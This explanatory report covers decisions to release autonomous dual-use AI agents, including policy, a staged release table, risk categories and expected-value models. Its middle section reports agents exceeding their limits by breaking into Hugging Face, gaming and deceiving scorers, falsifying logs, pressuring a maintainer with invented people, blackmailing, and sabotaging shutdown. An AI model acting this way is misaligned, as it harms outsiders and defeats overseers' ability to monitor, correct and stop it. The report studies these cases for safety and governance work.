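# Deciding whether to release highly autonomous AI systems with military and civilian uses

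## What is decided when an autonomous AI system is released

A highly autonomous AI system plans and carries out long tasks, using software tools or machines, with little human direction. Businesses want such systems to save labour, and armed forces want them for their speed. Each time a developer builds a more capable one, someone has to decide whether to release it, when, and to whom. Release means any step that lets more people or systems use a model, from giving the developer's own staff access to letting anyone with a large enough computer run it. The people who decide weigh a military or economic advantage against several kinds of harm, including the chance that the system pursues its own goals despite human attempts to control it.

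Most systems of this kind are agents, which are AI models with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that work towards a task over many steps. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send email and manage files, uses much the same definition. The model is often a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models that count as frontier change each year.

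### One agent, two customers

One example of a highly autonomous system is an agent that finds flaws in software. An operator gives it a program's code and a goal. The agent reads the code, picks out places where the program might mishandle unusual input, writes test inputs, runs the program on them and studies the crashes. Once it can trigger a flaw reliably, it writes up the finding and moves on. The job may last days without a person typing anything.

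A bank can use an AI agent to find flaws in its own payment software, and an armed force can use the same agent to find flaws in the software of an enemy's power grid. The work differs only in the last step, when the bank has the agent write a patch and the armed force has it write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. The agent is therefore dual use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes, or both protective and harmful ones.

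After the developer Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, the former White House adviser Dean Ball wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that such models are both weapons and business software. JPMorgan Chase was among the firms that joined Anthropic's project to patch the flaws Mythos found. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, also addresses both civilian and military uses. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists community banks and rural hospitals among the possible users of frontier models. It also has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, decide which models are capable enough to need government review. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*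 (2026), described the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

How autonomous an agent is depends only partly on how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. A very capable agent can be designed to stop and ask, while a weak one can run alone on a simple job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats autonomy as something the people deploying an agent allow, and divides it into five levels. At the bank, the lowest level would be an engineer calling the agent to check one piece of code. At the second, the agent would suggest where to look and the engineer would run every test. At the third, the agent would run the tests, while the engineer approved its actions or could reverse them. At the fourth, it would work through the whole program within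 fixed limits, and at the fifth, the engineer would no longer follow the work. Highly autonomous systems operate at the top two levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most agents are not fully autonomous.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that an agent can have more autonomy only if people direct and check it less often or less strictly. An engineer who approves every test can catch a mistake before it does damage, but the agent then works no faster than the engineer reads. The developer decides how capable the agent is, but once a bank or an armed force has it, that organization largely decides how much to let it act without supervision.

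### The organisations involved

The developers are the companies that train the models. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, while Meta, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded after the first international AI safety summit in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its US counterpart is CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, buys and uses AI systems for the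 armed forces.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, as Space.com noted in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so an agency that writes about super intelligence may be describing ordinary software.

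### The steps of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model along a range. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) follows this approach and calls the common division of models into open and closed a false dichotomy. Six steps along the range matter for a system with military uses.

| Step | Who decides | Can anyone undo it? |
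|---|---|---|
| Internal use by the developer's staff | The developer | Yes, the developer can stop at once |
| Government testers | The developer, under voluntary agreements; the US government has influence | Yes, but testers keep what they have learned |
| Selected partners | The developer, in 2026 partly at the US government's request | Yes, but partners keep the agent's results |
| Paid public access | The developer; a government can force a withdrawal | Yes, within hours, but customers keep the results |
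| Open weights | The developer, or whoever leaks the files | No |
| Installation in a weapon or command system | The armed force; the developer only through its contract | The force can remove the system, but cannot reverse an attack |

The steps are listed roughly in order of how much control the developer loses over the system. A model can skip steps, and an armed force may install one that the public never sees.

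Internal use is easy to overlook because it needs no launch, but the flaw-finding agent is already at work at this stage, perhaps on the developer's own code. The main US constraints on this step are voluntary. In August 2026, Axios's *Scoop* (2026) described an unpublished White House framework under which developers would limit their employees' access to a new model during a 30-day government review and keep detailed logs of who used it. Six companies that signed a separate accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

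Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error (*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). British government testers depend on foreign companies and Washington for access. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's testing institute until a US review was complete. In October, Reuters relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The British AI minister then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models,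 but warned against assuming that any such outcome is permanent (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

In a restricted release, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos to selected partners, the developer chooses the users and can change or withdraw the conditions. The model normally stays on computers the developer controls, and a partner such as a bank sends its requests over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to Toby Shevlane's "structured access", in which a developer can enforce rules of use, monitor users and cut them off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group so that, if a problem appears, the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption.

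Paid public access uses the same technical arrangement with far more customers. It can end quickly, as it did in June 2026. On June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute; it received an answer just before 9:58 that evening and an error message at 9:59. Sessions already under way also ended with an error, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic had restored access worldwide by July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

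A withdrawal of this kind only stops future use. If the bank's agent had been halfway through a repair, the repair would have stayed half finished. Whoever had asked the agent to look for flaws, whether the bank or someone trying to break into it, would still have a record of those it had already found.

Who decides on partner and public access in the United States is disputed. The Center for American Progress, a policy group hostile to the administration, argues that Washington now runs a licensing system in all but name. Its best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company launched in late June to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and changed course at the government's request. But the executive order rules out reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, and the White House said that it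 neither approved nor disapproved the later broad release, as Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI needed no licence but had watched a competitor lose its best product in an evening two weeks earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models, though none had become law by December. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models even before internal use.

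Publishing a model's weights is the only form of access that nobody can withdraw. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* advises publishing weights only after a closed period and only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The White House framework, as Axios described it, covers only closed models and leaves open ones unrestricted once they are released.

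The armed force decides, under its own rules for approving weapons, whether to install the model in a weapon or command system. If it runs the model on a closed military network, the developer may be unable to switch the model off, and control then depends on the operators. With a human in the loop, a person must start each action. With a human on the loop, the system starts actions itself while a person watches and can interrupt. If the flaw-finding agent shuts down a power grid in two seconds, a person on the loop has only that long to interrupt it.

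### Three risks that need different safeguards

The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, sorts the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks such as mass unemployment. Systemic risks build up over many releases, so they matter less to the decision about any single one. The report classes loss of control, when people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, as a malfunction. For a release decision, it helps to treat AI goals that conflict with the operators' goals as a separate category, because an agent that works against its operators requires different precautions from one that makes mistakes.

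Misuse is harm that people intend. For example, a criminal might buy access to the flaw-finding agent, or steal the bank's password, and break into other banks. Developers try to prevent this by checking customers and by training models to refuse harmful requests. Dual use makes refusal hard, because the bank and the criminal may type the same request. Scale AI worked with CAISI on a test of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous purposes and ran about 30 frontier models on it. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dual use, they answered it in most cases, FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A request to find a software flaw is at least as ambiguous as a chemistry question of this kind. What counts as misuse also depends on who is judging, since the armed force acquired the agent precisely to attack the power grid.

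A malfunction is a failure that nobody intends. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could carry out sub-tasks alone but did not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The bank's agent might test a flaw on the live payment system instead of a copy and halt payments. Some malfunctions don't show in the result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to test agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way. An agent could switch off a fraud check to make the final test run, and still pass the test because it had repaired the bank's flaw.

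A competing goal is an aim that a system pursues even though it conflicts with what its operators want. Its opposite is alignment, the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and operators intend. "Aim" here describes where the system's behaviour leads and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Suppose that training rewarded the agent for each flaw it confirmed. When the bank tells it to stop, the agent might hide a spare login so that it can continue searching. Better skills would fix many malfunctions, but they would make this agent harder to catch.

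None of the usual safeguards deals with all three cases. Selling only to customers whose identity the developer has verified keeps many criminals out, but it doesn't prevent the halted payments or the hidden login, because an honest bank runs the same model with the same defects. Testing the agent on a copy of the bank's software catches many malfunctions, but it also makes the agent more dependable for a thief who later steals access. The test may also mislead the bank about a competing goal if the agent can tell the copy from the live system and behaves well only in the copy. Narrow permissions and a log of every step help against both malfunctions and competing goals, provided someone reads the log. They offer little protection against an operator who misuses the agent, since the operator grants the permissions and keeps the log.

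The developer's power to cut off access can help against all three if someone notices the problem in time. Open weights and closed military networks take away that power, so a model that is acceptable at one step of release may be unacceptable at the next, even if the model itself is unchanged.

### Five questions for every case

Decisions about nuclear weapons, dangerous viruses and AI models differ in almost every detail, but the same questions apply to each of them.

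1. What benefit did the supporters of the decision claim, and for whom? The bank's repaired software and the armed force's way into the power grid are different benefits, even though one agent provides both.
2. What risk did anyone estimate, and on what evidence? Part of the answer is the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists because of other available systems. If criminals can already download an equally good flaw-finder, it is smaller.
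3. By what rule did they compare the two? Some decision-makers set a risk threshold, the highest probability of a stated harm that they will accept. AI developers more often set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. Others give weight to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, which favours steps that someone can still reverse.
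4. Who decided, and who else had the power to stop it?
5. What happened, and could anyone still change course once the results were known?

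## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and other evidence of agents acting against instructions

### Why different goals can lead to the same conduct

Concern about competing goals predates today's agents. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system that pursues almost any goal efficiently will tend to acquire resources, protect itself and resist changes to the goal, because these help it succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling such intermediate aims instrumental, meaning that they serve some further end.

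If the bank's flaw-finding agent has the goal of confirming as many flaws as possible, more computers let it test more code, extra passwords let it reach more programs, and a shutdown ends its search. An agent with the goal of composing music would have similar reasons to acquire computers and avoid a shutdown. Neither agent has to be hostile to people to have these reasons. Bostrom described only a tendency, however, and an agent may find that obedience serves its goal better, particularly if its operators would notice resistance.

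*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a formal version of part of this argument. The paper models an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a value, and the agent follows the plan that collects the most reward over time. The paper defines a state's power as the reward such an agent could collect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose one action leads to a copy of every outcome that another action offers, and to further outcomes as well. The paper proves that, across all the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, the action with more options is the better choice at least as often as the other.

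In a simple example, an agent can accept shutdown, which is one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. Its reward depends only on the end state it reaches, and four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the possible assignments, so the best plan avoids shutdown in the other three quarters.

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best plan in a finite environment it fully understands, and whose options have the right symmetry. It also counts all the shuffled reward functions equally, whereas developers use training to favour some aims over others. Language models are not perfect planners, and Turner has since objected to people citing the theorem as evidence about trained systems. The theorem makes it unsurprising that a perfect planner would avoid shutdown, but we can learn how often real agents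 do so only by observing them.

### Chasing a score or pursuing a lasting goal

Much of the misconduct that testers have observed has a simpler explanation. Developers train models partly by trial and error. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even if the high score came from an unintended trick. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI gave an example in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. During training, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward.

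Such cheating is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

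An agent that seeks only a score has nothing left to pursue once it has the score, while one with a lasting goal would keep pursuing it from task to task and might behave well in tests so that its developer releases it. The victim of a break-in may see no difference, since an agent that breaks into a server for a high score can do as much damage there as one with larger aims. Developers may be able to stop an agent from cheating for a score by repairing the scorer or removing an impossible task, but an agent with a lasting goal could pass every repaired test.

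### The intrusion and its discovery

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it during an internal test. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. An independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

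In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. Many of the tasks may be impossible; OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. The company was running tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

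About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with more safeguards.

On July 8, agents with impossible tasks began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. More than 50 had joined within a few hours. Wijk and colleagues found that by July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up work, assigned owners to projects and adopted rules for when one agent could veto another's plan. One agent with a large budget for further work sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

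The agents gained access to the internet and found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. On July 11 hundreds of them dropped other projects to attack the company, and about 700 took part in all. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage joined. According to OpenAI, they went from a first foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. Early on July 12 many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

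OpenAI did not recognise the attack while it was under way, despite weeks of warnings. In May, agents in training had left notes for one another on the same service, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On June 27, staff traced an alert from a security tool to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. Staff paused the hacking tests, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

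A further alert on July 19, about suspicious activity inside OpenAI, finally exposed the agents. The next day staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation. By then the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on July 25 and later paused other training.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

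OpenAI said the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding the solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They did not use these flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each one.

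The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. They warned that they had not checked these classifications in detail and that the two motives often overlapped. Still, the agents already had the answers, so stealing them is a weak explanation by itself. The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI used no scorer that read their records, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

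Claims about what the agents believed or wanted rest mostly on their chains of thought, the text a model generates while it works through a problem. This text may not match the process that produces the model's actions. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked on this point, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the permitted scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. These statements cast doubt on an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking and was merely completing a task.

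A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this deceptive. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which one did.

At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in altering the records of their own actions, nearly always to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. All were small and obvious experiments, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An organisation that relies on logs to supervise its agents, as the bank might, should take these false entries seriously even though no agent hid a major action this way.

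Some agents risked failing their own task to help the others, which is the hardest behaviour to explain. They ran experiments that might end their run, or arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped. An agent pursuing only its own score would not do this unless it thought the score was already lost. Some agents wrote that theirs was, while others described their help as altruistic. OpenAI traced the cooperation to training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool. In some training runs, agents had also begun to cooperate through other channels, and training had reinforced this.

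These agents therefore knowingly pursued a competing goal, but there is much less evidence that they had a lasting one. Almost everything they did was meant to pass ExploitGym or to help other agents pass it. However, on July 19, agents running on a different research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A harmful project can thus continue across models even if no single agent plans that far ahead.

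The independent investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their text. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, but no access to the research model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

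### The British tests

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. One of the best-described cases comes from AISI. In July 2026 the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks, to compare an existing network with a new one. Each agent had to break into the network and retrieve a flag. The testers switched off the developers' hacking filters and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

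In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm.

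Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These figures suggest a difference between the models, but they are weaker evidence than they appear because the runs were not independent. Most of the misbehavior was part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Repeating the experiment could give quite different percentages.

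The design of the tests also encouraged the behaviour, because errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task without going outside its scope. In a separate account of the tests, OpenAI pointed out that the prompt named the networks that agents could attack but did not specify what they could do on the open internet. AISI accepted this, but replied that impossible tasks could not be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. It could not determine whether the agents realised that the people they contacted were real. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", after the genie of folklore that grants a wish in a way its owner never intended.

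AISI simulated everything in its next test, including the outside targets, to avoid endangering outsiders. On September 28 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they depend on. A pre-release version of Astra without its hacking filters completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

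Yet OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's simulation of 54,218 of its own programming tasks, monitors flagged severe misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be right, because everyday programming rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas a hard hacking task does. The British figure also counts completed attacks, so part of the rise may come from greater skill rather than more frequent attempts. The British test is closer to the intended use for an armed force that wants an agent for hacking.

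### Earlier laboratory studies and their critics

Before 2026, most of the evidence came from staged scenarios. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. In its best-known scenario, a model working as a fictional company's email assistant learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, gave models simple problems to solve and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, up to 97% of the time in certain versions of the test.

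Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models in the shutdown tests resisted because their instructions conflicted. When they told the models plainly that accepting shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared in the cases they tried. Palisade replied that some later models still interfered with the shutdown mechanism after being explicitly told not to. The wording of a prompt has a large effect on the results, so neither study gives a general rate of resistance.

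*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK institute, makes a broader criticism of research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that operators do not share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The paper argues that the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, read human traits into animal behaviour and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. It finds the same faults in the AI studies, which often had no proper control condition and described models in terms of human intentions.

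Lynch conceded part of this in an interview for Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. He described closing off the model's alternatives until the harmful act seemed the best option left. But he denied that the researchers had told the model to do it, arguing that it could always recognise the harm and accept being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger argued that they had prominently presented the work as a stress test and that researchers were not necessarily to blame when others misread it.

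Some of these criticisms don't apply to the events of July 2026, because nobody wrote a script to tempt the agents towards Hugging Face and the targets were real. The warning about attributing human traits to agents still applies, especially to the reports of altruism among them, because those reports depend on chains of thought that another model selected and summarised.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor accept that models can misbehave but dispute that this would lead to catastrophe. They argue that an organisation would not normally give a system power over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work. They would rely on ordinary protections such as narrow permissions, monitoring and audits, which work whatever the system's aims.

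The Hugging Face case supports them in part. Locking the agents out ended their access, and OpenAI might have prevented the intrusion if it had stopped the tests after the alert on June 27. But the agents acquired power over Hugging Face's servers without anyone giving it to them, during a test meant to establish what they could do before anyone relied on them. The ordinary protections were in place, but OpenAI did not act on what they revealed, even though it had more experience with such agents than almost any other company.

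### From a rate of misconduct to a risk estimate

The 29.2% for Astra is the share of runs in which the model, with its filters off, completed one kind of attack on simulated targets. It is not the chance of a disaster, because such an attack would end in catastrophe in the real world only if the agent also reached something that can cause very great harm, avoided detection for long enough, and withstood attempts to stop it. No test described here measured all of those probabilities, which depend on where the organisation installs the agent as well as on the model.

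In preliminary tests after the intrusion, OpenAI found that models on ExploitGym attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This supports a restricted release over an unprotected one, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they concerned a kind of failure it already knew about.

Low rates can also mislead. If no catastrophe occurs in 54,218 simulated tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 at the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day could have about 55 catastrophes a day. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the simulated ones. OpenAI cautions in its safety documentation for Astra that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

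Multiplying a failure rate by the number of agents gives a reliable estimate of total failures only if the agents fail independently. If each of 1,200 agents had a separate 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join. On July 11 hundreds joined within hours, because one agent found a way in and told the others. An armed force that runs many copies of one model on a shared network can't assume independent failures either.

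Test results are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions and for finding what makes misconduct more likely. Impossible tasks, long running times and contact with other agents all raised the risk in July, and an operator can limit each of them. The tests also show how quickly an organisation notices a problem. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents nine days after it started. The company could then shut down every copy of the research model because it held them all.

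## Weighing a benefit against a small chance of catastrophe

A developer may learn from tests that further work would make a system safer. The developer must still judge whether the improvement is worth the wait. Competitors usually influence that judgment, but the reasoning is easier to follow for a developer with no competitors.

### Releasing now or later

Suppose that releasing a system now would bring a benefit V, with a 3% chance of a catastrophe in which society would lose the benefit and suffer a further loss L. If the developer instead delayed the release to work on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 1%, but the benefit would shrink by 5% because people would get it later.

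The usual way to compare such choices is by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results:

- Release now: 0.97V − 0.03L
- Delay: 0.99 × 0.95V − 0.01L = 0.9405V − 0.01L

Delay gives up 0.0295V, where V is the system's benefit, and avoids 0.02L, where L is the damage a catastrophe would do on top of the lost benefit. Delay is therefore better when L exceeds about 1.475V. If the system would bring a benefit of $100 billion, the developer should wait if L is more than about $147.5 billion.

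Other inputs move the break-even point a long way:

| Chance of catastrophe now | Chance after the delay | Cost of the delay | Delay is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 5% of V | 1.5V |
| 3% | 1% | 10% of V | 4V |
| 3% | 2.5% | 5% of V | 8.75V |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 5% of V | 24V |
| 3% | 1% | 1% of V | 0 |

A delay that reduces the benefit V by only 1% is worthwhile even if the possible loss L is zero, because it makes society more likely to get the benefit at all. But a delay that barely reduces the risk is hard to justify unless L is very large.

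The developer can also decide never to release the system, which has an expected value of zero. Releasing after the delay is better than never releasing as long as L is below about 94V. Above that, even a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high, and the developer should keep working or give up the project.

### Growth against extinction

If the benefit, V, is higher income and the loss, L, is everyone's life, the two need a common unit. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) measures both in utility, the well-being people get from what they consume.

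In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it also brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to run the AI and, if it survives, keeps the level of consumption it has reached. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the annual risk times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so the value is roughly 6. Growth of 10% divided by a risk of 1% is 10, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

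How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of a year of life is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This value reaches 10 only when consumption has grown about 55-fold. In this case, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction.

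When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would give only 7, so people who are already fairly well off have little to gain from more consumption and much to lose. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is just 57% higher than today. Society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

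The answer is also sensitive to the annual risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right.

Jones's second model is closer to a release decision, because the whole risk comes at once. It gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in exchange for different benefits:

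| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% comes from a limit on utility. At γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise utility from 6 to 7, a gain of about 14% of the maximum. Ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of this gain in present value anyway, so the AI adds only about 7%.

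A 3% chance of extinction would be acceptable for 10% growth if γ is 2, but not if γ is 3. Jones calls his annual risk figures made up, and he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, so his results are better evidence about which assumptions matter than about how much risk to accept. He also leaves out the option to wait while safety research reduces the risk, and that reduction makes delay attractive in the example above.

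### If AI also lengthens life

In Jones's model, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29% when AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The increase is large because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In a version of Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, discounting future well-being less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on death rates. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer.

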